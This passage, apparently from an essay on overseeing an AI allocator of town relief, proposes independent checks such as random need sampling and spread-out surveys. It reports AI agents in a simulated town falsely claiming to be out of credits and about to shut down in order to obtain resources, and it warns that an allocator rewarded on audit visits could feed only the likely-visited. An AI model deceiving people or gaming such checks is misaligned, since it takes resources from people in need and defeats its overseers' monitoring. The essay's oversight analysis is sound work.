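Any of these objectives can fail if the data are wrong, so the town needs checks that the allocator doesn't run. The most useful is a measure of need that isn't part of the allocator's score. Each month, an independent visitor could check whether 100 randomly chosen residents have enough to eat. If 300 of the town's 10,000 residents are unfed, there is only about a 5% chance that the visitor will meet none of them. Sampling the whole town also finds hungry people who aren't on the relief office's list.

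The town should use this metric as an alarm. If satisfaction rises while more people go hungry, the council should stop paying for festivals until it knows why. But if the council starts rewarding the allocator for good results on the visits, the allocator may learn to feed the people most likely to be visited.

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city in which AI models run the households, firms and government. Its sample report to the government model shows why homelessness and average happiness should appear as separate figures. In one month, the homeless rate rises from 8% to 11.75%, which is 15 more people in a city of 400, while average happiness falls only from 0.956 to 0.952. The report is an example of the model's input, not an experimental result, but a model that used only average happiness would have little reason to respond to the rise in homelessness.

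The visitor should also check what people and AI systems report against records. In the Emergence World town run on Claude, which recorded no crimes, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception. In nearly all of them, agents asked for credits they didn't need. Typically, an agent told others it had no credits left and would shut down, when records showed it still had some. False claims can take food from hungry people. If 100 well-fed residents also claimed packages and the town handed out its 1,000 packages at random, about 91 hungry people would miss out.

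Another check is to spread the satisfaction survey over time. If a festival raises everyone's satisfaction by one point for a single day, a survey on that day will show a benefit 30 times the month's average. Asking a few randomly chosen people each day would avoid this. A survey months later would show whether any of the benefit lasted, but the council shouldn't use it to judge housing, because people can get used to a good house and still need it.

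The town also has to count the people who don't answer. If hungry residents answer 3 and everyone else answers 7, the town's average rises from 6.6 to 6.71 when the 300 unfed people stop answering, although nobody's life has improved. This increase is slightly larger than the one the festival was expected to produce. The town can prevent this by scoring each missing person as 0, which lowers the average to 6.51. Some of them will just have been busy, so the town should also try to find out why they didn't answer.

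Finally, the town can ask whether people approve of the trade-off once they know about it. It could ask half of a random sample whether they were glad the festival went ahead, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that 300 people went without food because the money went to the festival. If far fewer people in the second group were glad, it would mean the festival's popularity depended on people not knowing this.

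Publishing the budget may not be enough to inform the people it affects. Rehm had AI agents vote on a law that would remove one member of the group. The agents cast 8% of their votes in favour when a preview named the agent who would have to leave, but 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Showing the agents the law's full text didn't close the gap. People may react differently, but readers of a budget that lists "700 packages" could similarly overlook the 300 people who get none.

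Naming the losers isn't neutral either, since Rehm's agents voted down some laws that would have saved the rest of the group. The question should therefore describe both what people would gain from the festival and what they would lose. The town should also report hungry residents' answers separately, because the other 9,000 can easily outvote them. If the people who would go unfed understand the trade and still want the festival, the allocator hasn't tricked them into contentment. If only well-fed residents want it, the town may be treating the hungry unfairly even when everyone is fully informed, and better data can't settle whether it is.
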